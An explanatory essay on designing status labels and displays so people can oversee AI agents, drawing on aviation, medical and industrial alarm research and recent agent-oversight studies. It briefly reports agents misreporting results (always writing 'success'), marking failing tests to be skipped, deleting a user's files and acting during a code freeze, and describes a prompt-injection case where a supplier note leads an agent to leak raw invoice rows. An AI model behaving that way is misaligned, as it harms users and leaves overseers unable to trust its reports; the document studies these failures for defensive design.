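When a patient had a condition that the AI wrongly rated as unlikely, clinicians were more likely to leave it untreated, as automation bias would predict. More surprisingly, withholding the rating led to just as many untreated conditions. Before seeing these cases, clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves. They still seem to have treated the missing rating somewhat like evidence that the condition was absent.

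Withholding the ratings did prevent the extra unnecessary treatments, so the clinicians had not ignored the message altogether. But Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. They offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral to mean it had found nothing, or the conditions the AI did rate may have come to mind more easily than the ones it left out.

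Clinicians who had never used such a tool at work left 13 percentage points more conditions untreated when the AI withheld its rating than when they worked alone. For experienced users, the increase was two points. Training might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test these differences formally. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the later errors. Even so, the result suggests that overseers may not take the label literally when an agent's action is marked "not assessed".

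Other studies of medical images had mixed results. Bernstein and Atalay also found that radiologists missed more abnormalities when an AI gave wrong results. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted the AI's result in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality. They might have missed some of these without the AI, however, and its help raised their overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.90, so an AI can improve a reader's overall performance even if the reader usually accepts its misses.

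People are sometimes quite good at rejecting an AI's mistakes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 52 instances in which at least five of seven radiologists identified a fracture that the AI had missed. That analysis included only cases where most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, so it can't show how often they accepted its misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person.

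Radiologists may do better than many overseers of agents would, because they look at the same image as the AI and can see a fracture themselves, whereas an overseer who reads "No passwords found" usually hasn't looked at any of the files.

### When the agent misreads the silence

Agents also receive blank results, and many of the programs they use follow a version of the dark-cockpit principle. For example, a command that creates a folder normally prints nothing if it succeeds. The search program grep prints nothing if it finds no match, but it also returns a code of 0 for a match, 1 for no match or 2 for an error. Error messages go to a separate output channel. If the software around an agent passes on only the ordinary output, a search that found nothing and a search that failed both look blank. The agent may report "No passwords found" in either case, and the overseer then sees that confident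 statement rather than the blank result that might have raised a question.

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost the files of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was experimenting with it, after apparently mistaking a failed command for a successful one. According to an article stored as AI Incident Database's *Report 6120* (2025), the agent misinterpreted a single failed command and "hallucinated a series of file operations" before permanently deleting his work. A forum thread by anuraag2601, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, quotes the agent's explanation that the command to create the destination folder "likely failed silently".

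If the folder didn't exist, that would explain the loss. On Windows, a command to move a file into a missing folder can rename the file instead. When an agent moves several files this way, each can overwrite the one before, until only the last is left. How the loss happened is less certain than the loss itself, because the agent's explanation was a guess made afterwards and the database holds only one news report of the incident. In any case, the agent could have taken the simple precaution of listing the new folder before moving anything, since a missing folder would have produced an error.

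## What must a set of status labels distinguish, and how can it be tested?

A search that finds nothing and a search that crashes can both leave a blank screen, although only the second needs repeating. Separate labels would prevent this confusion, but an agent and its tools can be in thousands of states, and nobody could learn a label for each. Designers therefore have to decide which states can safely share a label.

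Asaf Degani, whose cruise control drove him into an intersection, and the computer scientist Michael Heymann present their method for deciding this in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a specification. Engineers have used it successfully on computer hardware, according to *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, and some researchers use it to look for mode confusion. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that failures often come from interactions nobody expected. Formal verification suits this problem because a search through a model reaches rare situations as easily as common ones.

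### Degani and Heymann's method

The analyst starts by modelling the machine as a set of states, with arrows for the events that move it from one state to another. Some events are user actions, such as pressing a button. Others happen automatically, and the user may not see them.

The analyst then describes the task by grouping the states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. For example, a driver has to know whether the car will hold its speed, but not which gear it is in.

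The next step is to model what the user can know. This model has a state for each thing the display can show, and its arrows are the changes that the display, the manual and any training lead the user to expect. It describes a well-trained user who remembers everything they were taught and reads the display correctly, not how real users think.

Finally, the analyst runs the two models together. Both start in their initial states and receive the same events, except that an event the user can't see changes only the machine's state. A computer follows every possible sequence of events and records each pair of states it reaches, one from the machine and one from the user's model. The search ends because the number of pairs is finite. The analyst then checks the pairs for three kinds of fault.

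- In an error state, the user's model indicates that the machine is in one group of states when it is really in another.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's model doesn't include. Some later papers call this a restricting state.
- In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine can't make.

A user in an error state is already wrong about what the machine is doing, whereas a user in a blocking or augmenting state may be wrong only about what can happen next.

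### When two states may share a label

Under this method, two machine states may share a label only if the right action is the same in both, and remains the same in both after every sequence of events that looks alike to the user.

In symbols, let r(p) be the right action in state p, and let δ(p, s) be the state that the machine reaches from p after the sequence of events s. Write s ≈ t if two sequences look alike, meaning that the user presses the same controls and receives the same notices in both. States p and q may then share a label only if

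r(δ(p, s)) = r(δ(q, t)) for all s ≈ t,

where s is a sequence that can occur from p, and t is one that can occur from q. If both sequences are empty, this reduces to r(p) = r(q), which is the first half of the condition.

Degani's car shows why labels must also separate states that call for different actions later. While his foot was on the accelerator, the right action was the same whether the cruise control had no speed in force or had one that he was overriding. Once he lifted his foot on the exit ramp, he needed to brake much sooner if he had only been overriding it, so the two states should not have shared a label.

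The condition also covers changes that the user can't see. If such a change alters which action is right, relabelling the earlier state won't help, because the user can't tell that the machine has left it. The display has to signal the change when it happens, for instance by showing a new label.

### An agent with five end states

Suppose an agent edits a program and a separate checking program then tests the result. If a test fails, the agent goes back to work. When the overseer returns, the agent is in one of five states.

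| End state | Right action |
|---|---|
| Finished and checked | Accept the work |
| Finished but unchecked | Run the checks |
| Finished with the check broken | Repair the checking program, then run it |
| Stopped at a limit on time or cost | Raise the limit and resume, or take over |
| Waiting for permission | Answer the request |

Suppose the display shows "Complete" for the first four states and "Needs you" for the last. Those four states form six pairs, and the right action differs in every pair, so "Complete" fails the first half of the condition six times.

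Running the combined model shows what would go wrong. Suppose the user has learned that "Complete" means the agent has finished and the checks have passed, and believes that a "Rerun checks" button will produce a fresh result at any time. A "Working" label means the agent is still running. The machine has six states and the display has three, so 18 pairs are conceivable, but the search reaches only six.

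| Machine | Display | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Working | None |
| Finished and checked | Complete | None |
| Finished but unchecked | Complete | Error: the user accepts work that nobody has tested |
| Finished with the check broken | Complete | Error, and augmenting: "Rerun checks" can't produce a result |
| Stopped at a limit | Complete | Error, and blocking: the agent could resume, but the user doesn't expect it to |
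| Waiting for permission | Needs you | None |

If the display also showed "Working" for an agent that was waiting for permission, that would be another augmenting fault. The user would expect the agent to finish by itself, but it couldn't until somebody answered. The developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* had this experience when they found an agent idle behind a spinner.

To find the smallest adequate set of labels, the analyst first groups together the states in which the same action is right. The analyst then checks, for each group and each event, whether the event sends all the group's members to the same group. If it doesn't, the analyst splits the group, and repeats the check until no more splits are needed. Each resulting group gets a label. Engineers use almost the same procedure to remove redundant states from digital circuits. The procedure becomes more complicated when some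 controls work in only some of the states, and there may then be more than one smallest set. Heymann and Degani later published an algorithm that generates a display for such machines.

The right action is different for each of the five states in this example, so the smallest set has five labels. In another task, some states might have the same right action and could share a label.

| How the overseer works | Fewest labels | States that can share a label |
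|---|---|---|
| Runs the checks and repairs them if necessary | 5 | None |
| Reads the work by hand unless a check has passed, and has no way to run or repair checks | 4 | Unchecked and check broken |
| Accepts any finished work, because it is for a demonstration they will soon discard | 3 | Checked, unchecked and check broken |

The word "Complete" could therefore be adequate for the demonstration but dangerous for a billing system, even if the software showed it under identical conditions. Designers can't judge a set of labels without knowing what its readers have to decide. A product that serves all three kinds of overseer needs the five labels, though it could let the third kind hide the differences.

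A display could split the five labels across two fields. One would describe the run as "finished", "stopped at limit" or "waiting", and the other would describe the check as "passed", "not run" or "broken". Two short lists are easier to learn than one long one, particularly if the designer later adds more states. But a summary screen might show only the first field, and overseers would again be unable to tell whether a finished run had passed its check.

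Silent changes can also make a label wrong. Suppose the checks pass and someone, perhaps the agent itself, then edits a file. The work is now finished but unchecked, so the right action is to rerun the checks rather than accept it. A label that still reads "checked" creates an error state. The software can avoid this by tying the check to an exact version of the files and changing the label whenever the files change. One of the false reports that Yang and colleagues collected had this defect, as it described a live service as healthy based on a health result for an older version.

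A development team can apply the test without formal software. It lists the states in which a run can end, marks those that share a label, and asks whether an overseer would ever need to treat any two of them differently. The team can then cause each state deliberately and note which label appears. For example, it can stop the checking program halfway, set the time limit to a few seconds, or edit a file after the tests have passed. Five states give at most ten pairs to compare, but 20 states can give up to 190, and a computer search becomes worthwhile.

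### Task states in agent protocols

Two open standards already define status words for agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies give each other tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools. Here is how the five end states would appear in each standard, assuming the remote agent or tool does its own checking.

| End state | A2A | MCP, November 2025 | MCP, July 2026 |
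|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and checked | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Finished but unchecked | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Finished with the check broken | Completed | Completed, or failed if the tool reports an error | Completed |
| Stopped at a limit | No state of its own, but probably failed | Failed, if the tool reports an error | Completed, even if the tool reports an error |
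| Waiting for permission | Input required, or authorisation required | Input required | Input required |

Both standards distinguish waiting from finishing, which prevents the idle-spinner problem if the application displays the difference. Neither has a state that shows whether anyone has checked the work.

The last two columns differ because "completed" changed its meaning in 2026. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2025) describes, a task "failed" if its tool returned a result marked as an error. Under the newer version, specified in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, that task counts as "completed", and "failed" is reserved for faults in the protocol itself, such as a request that the server couldn't process. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) lists this among the main changes in the release of 28 July 2026.

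Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain in *SEP-2663*, the proposal behind the change, that it maintains "a strong separation between protocol-level faults" and other faults. In their example, a task has the status "completed" and its result reads "Failed to process request: invalid input".

This makes sense for the software that carries the messages. A protocol fault leaves no result to collect, but a tool error produces one, which the software should deliver like any other. By Degani and Heymann's condition, a successful result and an error can share a label if the reader only has to deliver them, but not if the reader has to decide whether the job was done. An application that copies the status field onto an overseer's dashboard would therefore show "completed" for a task that failed. The result still carries its own error marker, but the application has to display that marker alongside the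 status.

The specification defines "completed" as meaning that the request "completed successfully", but the next sentence includes results marked as errors. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a shorter overview for developers, more accurately describes the operation as having "finished". The two versions are also incompatible, and Chang and McCaffrey suggest that developers who need both run them side by side. A company that did so could have two tools that use the same word for opposite outcomes.

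Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the "cancelled" label in the 2025 rules showed what had been commanded, which could differ from what was happening. A server that received a valid cancellation request had to mark the task as cancelled before replying. It was supposed to try to stop the work, but the task had to remain "cancelled" even if execution continued to the end. An overseer who tried to stop an agent from deleting files might read "cancelled" while the deletions went on.

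The 2026 rules separate a request to cancel a task from its outcome. The server only acknowledges the request, and the task may stay in "working" and then reach "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect. The status is now more informative, but this helps an overseer only if the application keeps checking it. Model Context Protocol allows an application to delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request. If the application then displays "Cancelled", the label again reflects only the overseer's request.

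A status can also change meaning over time. Each task may have a lifetime, after which the server may mark it as failed and then delete it. An overseer who checks after that could see "failed" or "task not found" and not know whether the tool had changed anything. The overseer should inspect the files or database before trying again, because a second attempt could repeat a payment or a deletion.

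### What "completed", "failed" and "cancelled" cover elsewhere

A2A has more states than MCP. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines a completed task as one that "has finished successfully" and a failed task as one that "has finished with an error". A task is "rejected" if the agent has decided not to perform it. This distinction helps an overseer because a rejected task should have changed nothing, while a failed one may have left work half done. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* counts completed, failed, cancelled and rejected tasks as terminal, meaning they can't start again.

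Products can lose these distinctions when they translate between interfaces. Corti's agents use A2A states, and one of its two interfaces for connecting to them shows "rejected" and "authorisation required" separately, while the other turns both into "failed" and adds a descriptive message. A rejected task is over, and its sender has to correct the cause, such as a lack of credits, whereas a task that requires authorisation can continue once somebody signs in. Merging them creates a blocking fault, because users have been taught that "failed" means the task can't continue. The message may make up for this if a person reads it, but a program that checks only the status will treat a task that needed a login as over.

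Akka, a toolkit for building agents, handles checking better than either protocol. Akka's *Enum Class TaskStatus* includes a state for a result that one of the developer's rules has rejected. The task is still open at that point, so the rejected result doesn't appear as completed. But Akka uses "failed" both when the model decides that it can't do the task and when it reaches its step limit. Raising the limit could fix the second problem but probably not the first.

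Akka also uses "cancelled" only for a task that ended before work began, for example because a task it depended on had failed. In MCP and A2A, the word covers any task cancelled before completion, including one that had already altered files. An overseer who moves from Akka to MCP or A2A could wrongly assume that a cancelled task has left nothing to clean up.

### Skipped checks on GitHub

GitHub, a site for sharing code, lets a project require certain checks to pass before anyone can merge a change. According to GitHub's documentation, the effect of a skipped check depends on how it was skipped.

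On GitHub, developers group automatic checks into jobs, and jobs into workflows. If a condition skips a single job, GitHub reports that job as "Success" and allows the merge. If a filter skips the whole workflow, perhaps because the change touched only files that the workflow ignores, the required check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge. Neither check ran, but the first looks like it passed and the second looks unfinished.

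"Success" fails the test because it covers both code that passed and code that nobody examined. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a spelling check is skipped on a change that contains no text. It is more serious when one job depends on another, because if the first job fails, GitHub by default skips the second and reports it as "Success". If the project's rules require only the second job, the change can go through even though the first job failed.

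"Pending" fails the second half of the condition. The label covers both a check that is about to run and one that will never run. In either case, a developer who has just submitted a change should wait a few minutes. After an hour, the developer should keep waiting in the first case and change the workflow's settings in the second, but can't tell which case it is because the same yellow dot has been showing the whole time in both.

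GitHub's underlying records are much more detailed than these two words. They store a check's progress separately from its conclusion, and the possible conclusions include "success", "failure", "skipped", "timed out" and "action required". Those values could distinguish most of the five end states, but the merge rule discards this information when it reduces them to a yes or a no, which is also when an overseer decides.

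### Signals from industrial instruments

Process industries have dealt with this problem for longer, because a control room receives thousands of measurements and some of them are always wrong. OPC UA, a widely used standard for industrial communication, gives each reading a status code that rates its quality as good, uncertain or bad. More detailed codes give a reason, such as a failed sensor, a lost connection or a last usable value that has stopped updating.

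The label "bad" describes a reading rather than the plant, so a temperature can be safe while its reading is bad because someone has unplugged the sensor. Agent displays often don't make this distinction. If a red cross can mean either that the tests found a fault or that they crashed, an overseer can't tell whether to repair the program or the tests.

The three categories correspond to relying on a value, using it with caution and not using it. A passed check, an unexamined result and a broken check would fit them reasonably well. But an instrument can only report problems it detects. A quality code based on the Texas City transmitter's own diagnosis would probably have read "good" even when the liquid was far above the transmitter's range.

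NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, went further in sorting signals by what people should do about them. A modern instrument can diagnose dozens of faults in itself, and NAMUR's recommendation NE 107 reduces them to four signals.

| Signal | What it means | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The reading is invalid because of a fault | Stop using it and arrange a repair |
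| Function check | The reading is temporarily invalid because someone is working on the instrument | Use another source until the work ends |
| Out of specification | The reading is probably less accurate than it should be | Use it with caution and look for the cause |
| Maintenance required | The reading is valid, but a part is wearing out | Keep using it and plan the maintenance |

A blocked pipe and a broken circuit can share the "failure" signal because an operator would ignore the reading in either case. A technician would treat the two faults differently, and can call up the detailed diagnosis. Designers of agent displays could likewise give a few labels to the person who accepts the work and the full record to the person who has to fix the agent.

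"Failure" and "function check" need separate labels, even though the reading is invalid in both, because an instrument undergoing a function check should soon return to normal by itself. An operator who could not distinguish them might send a technician to repair an instrument that another technician was already testing.

### Paused and switched-off alarms

The medical standard IEC 60601-1-8, which covers alarms on equipment such as patient monitors, makes a similar distinction between kinds of silence. "Alarm paused" means that the equipment gives no alarm signals for a limited time, for example while a nurse moves a patient, whereas "alarm off" lasts until somebody turns the alarms back on. The standard also has "audio paused" and "audio off" for equipment that has stopped making sounds but still shows visual alarms.

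When the nurse presses the button, someone must watch the patient directly, whether the alarms are paused or off. If the screen showed "alarms silenced" for both, nothing would go wrong for the first two minutes. When the pause ends, paused alarms will again warn of a falling heart rate, but alarms that were switched off will stay silent. Both are silent until then, so the states need separate labels from the start. The standard requires a dashed cross for a pause and a solid one for off.

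Monitors for agents could easily have the same problem. An engineer might suspend a checker for one run because it is raising false alarms, and a colleague might later disable it for the whole project. If both settings produce an empty alert list, overseers on the next run won't know whether the checker is running. Even the medical standard's labels help only people who look at the monitor, and the patient's next nurse may not know that anyone changed the setting.

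### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking account of the interpretation tools available, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

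The article doesn't prescribe any labels, but Degani and Heymann's method suggests that a manual explaining what "complete" means isn't enough. If one word covers four states that call for four different actions, a person who has read the manual and studies the screen still can't interpret the output correctly. More training wouldn't help, because the display doesn't show which of the four states applies. A provider might argue that the manual is enough, and whether regulators or courts would accept the stricter reading is an open question.

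Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the article wouldn't apply to them.

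### Where the method falls short

An analyst needs a correct model of the machine, and nobody has one for a large language model. The autopilots and cruise controls that researchers have analysed follow fixed rules, but an agent told to plan without acting may act anyway, as the Replit agent did during a code freeze. If the analyst's model had no "delete" event in planning mode, a search through it would find no fault in the display, even if the real agent could still delete things.

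For the end states, at least, the analyst can model the software around the agent instead. That software records when it ended a run, whether it did so because of a limit, what the checking program returned and whether a permission request is still open. Because the software has few states and follows rules, the analyst can prove that a label always matches those records, though not that the work meets the user's need. In the silent-defect experiment, the code passed its checks but broke a requirement, so it would still have been labeled "Finished and checked".

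The task model can be wrong too. It must specify a single right action for each state, but two overseers may reasonably disagree about whether to accept unchecked work, and the right choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the analyst overlooks a decision some overseers face, a vocabulary that is too small for them will pass the test.

Another weakness is that the method assumes an attentive user with perfect memory. A busy person may still confuse two states that the method proves this ideal user could tell apart. The crew at Three Mile Island, for instance, overlooked the lights for the feedwater valves, which were accurate. Some later formal methods add likely human errors to the model, such as skipped steps, but only tests with people can show how often users confuse two labels that differ on paper. There is little point in running those tests on a vocabulary that fails the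 formal test, however, because it will mislead even the ideal user.

Even well-defined status labels are unreliable if the agent chooses its own, as some agents in AppWorld did when they always wrote "success". The problem grows when agents work for each other. A2A lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal workings, so a company that uses another company's agent may have only that agent's claim that a task is "completed". The solution is to base each label on something other than the agent's claim.

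| Label | What should trigger it |
|---|---|
| Finished, checks passed | The run has ended, and a checking program that the agent can't alter has passed this exact version |
| Finished, not checked | The run has ended, and no check of this version has started |
| Finished, check broken | A check of this version started but ended without a usable result |
| Stopped at limit | The surrounding software ended the run when it reached the limit |
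| Waiting for permission | A request is open and has not expired |

The agent must not be able to alter the checking program, because some agents have marked failing tests to be skipped. When a remote agent reports "completed" and the overseer's own software has checked nothing, the display should show "Finished, not checked" and name the remote agent as the source of "finished". The agent's closing message can appear underneath, since it may explain what the agent tried and where it had trouble, but it should never be able to change the label.

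## Which displays reduce misreadings, and at what cost?

Experiments on how people read displays of an AI agent's work have mostly tested whole pages for reviewing a finished run or approving an action, rather than single labels. Some of these pages saved time or prevented bad approvals, but some also took more effort to use or made people more confident in wrong answers.

### Finding errors in an agent's trace

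*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research on how well people find errors using a trace, the record of an agent's steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and lists its plan, actions and summaries beside screenshots of the pages it visited.

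In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or take over the browser.

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the browser showed that the cart held only two.

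Noticing a problem didn't always help. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in the second study. The first was a flowchart of the main actions, and the second was a short written answer with links to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the requirements the answer had to meet, as a checklist, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum memberships didn't want to bring guests. The researchers made all three displays by hand, and participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

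| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written answer with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks could account for some of these differences. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent took a sensible series of steps but not whether it carried out each one properly. With the specification, some participants felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

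### Faster, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. A green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

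The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

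The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the two extra correct judgements.

The time saving is uncertain, because the 95% interval around −0.65 includes zero. Across all answers, right and wrong, the new interface saved only about 12 seconds. The interval for the rise in false confidence barely excludes zero.

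The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had filled in the marks from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check. The interface made the agent's account easier to read but didn't independently verify it. One participant said a check mark made the system seem "100% confident".

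The study may have underestimated the benefit of the new interface. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Showing what an action would lead to

A permission prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name,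 so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

The researchers compared four prompts, each with 20 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe. The volunteers rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire.

| Prompt | What it showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload |
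|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact action | The tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original instruction and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| Linked consequence | The same facts as the log, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

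In the invoice example, the last prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This statement was linked to the recorded events behind it. The prompt did not label the action a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the action with the instruction about summary totals.

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The full log and the linked consequence prompt contained the same facts, so the difference between their results shows the effect of how the facts were arranged. After adjusting for task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked prompt's arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. There is slightly stronger evidence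 that the linked prompt was quicker to use than the log.

Legitimate approvals fell too, so people seem to have become somewhat readier to refuse with the linked prompt. They also seem to have become better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. In the signal-detection terms used earlier, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the linked one when all the decisions in each group are pooled.

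The trade-off would be different in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are much rarer. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people responded as they did in the study, replacing the conventional prompt with the linked one would stop about three more unsafe actions. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and, at the median times, spend nearly five more hours on their decisions. That could be worthwhile if each unsafe action would leak a customer database, but not if it would only misplace a draft. After hundreds of harmless requests, people would probably also read less carefully than the volunteers did.

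The linked prompt was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a small diagram of how one file led to another might work better.

### A record that doesn't rely on the agent

The statement of consequences comes from a monitor, separate software that records each command the agent issues, including the exact file and recipient, and the effect the monitor observes. It also tracks where files came from. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the monitor links the fourth to all three, even though the agent may have copied from only one. This can link a harmless file to sensitive data, but it avoids missing a real link.

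Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the expected effect with the user's instructions and returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the monitor returns it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The record is too incomplete to judge this action | The monitor can't trace what went into report.csv |
| Violation | The record is complete, and the effect would break the user's rule | The file holds raw invoice rows |
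| Allowed | The record is complete, and the effect would break no rule | The file holds only totals |

The monitor checks whether the record is complete before it considers the other two verdicts, so missing evidence can't produce an "allowed".

The monitor does not use the agent's account because the hidden instructions that misled the agent about the invoices could also influence that account. An agent can also be wrong without an attacker, as in the pizza order. A monitor that recorded the contents of the cart would have listed two items, whatever the agent's log contained.

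In a test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate actions. The researchers then let it block every action it labeled a violation or unknown. With blocking, one agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 runs containing an attack, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. In separate runs without an attack, each agent completed four fewer tasks out of 120. Both agents ran on small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so the rates for current frontier models could be quite different.

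The monitor needs a complete record to work well. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking unknowns also prevented more legitimate tasks from being completed. The completion rate fell to 77%, compared with 83% when the record was complete.

An overseer could also come to trust the monitor too much. In the approval study, the statements of consequences were always correct, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this next, because a confidently worded but mistaken summary could cause the automation bias that the design is meant to prevent.

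### Alarms that show likelihood

A likelihood alarm has more than one level of warning, such as "possible fault" for weak evidence and "fault" for strong evidence, whereas an on/off alarm gives the same warning for both. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such an alarm in 1988 with four people, who did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

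In a later study, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. The on/off and graded alarm systems each produced 68 alerts per 100 containers of product. The graded system split these into 52 warnings, most of them false, and 16 alarms, of which 14 were real. People with the on/off system responded to about two thirds of the alerts. People with the graded system responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions.

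When people could check a container themselves, those with the on/off version checked 92% of the alerts. Those with the graded version checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms. Both groups now made equally few mistakes, but people with graded alarms got more of their other work done. An overseer who can inspect an agent's work might likewise benefit from graded alarms, mainly by saving time.

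Adding more alert levels doesn't always help. In a similar simulation in which people couldn't check the alerts, 10 of the 14 people with three levels of alert ignored nearly all the alerts at the lowest level. Those with a simple on/off alarm that required stronger evidence missed the fewest faults. By design, that alarm detected fewer faults than the others, but people responded to it so consistently that they still did better overall. Overseers may therefore ignore a "slight concern" mark on an agent's report.

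Other results are mixed. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with likelihood alarms might respond less often overall but were better at telling true alarms from false ones, particularly when busy. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a three-level alert gave student pilots no benefit over a two-level one. However, the alert levels depended on the distance between aircraft, which is arguably closer to urgency than to likelihood.

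Displays can also give different degrees of reassurance. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, examines how an alarm's form should depend on its reliability when people screen baggage in a simulated subway station. The likelihood alarm in the experiment has four levels, "danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe". An agent's report could similarly distinguish a file that clearly contains no passwords from one that only seems to contain none.

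These alarms work only if the levels match real differences in likelihood. In the chemical plant simulations, faults were common and participants learned in a training session how reliable each level was. Overseers of agents seldom get such practice.

### What designers have learned about mode displays

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers, of which 45 were on aircraft, 42 on automated driving and 16 on robots. Displays in cars and aircraft most commonly stated the mode in words, often with icons or colours. But designers used different words for similar modes, and many indicators dated from simpler machines. Pilots in modern cockpits often get only a three- or four-letter code and have to remember what it means for the flight.

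A more detailed display adds to the many signals already competing for a user's attention in an aircraft or car. The review cites pilots who rejected sound as the main way of showing a mode, and studies in which vibration worked but quickly became annoying. It concludes that existing displays are often too simple, yet hard to expand without overloading people.

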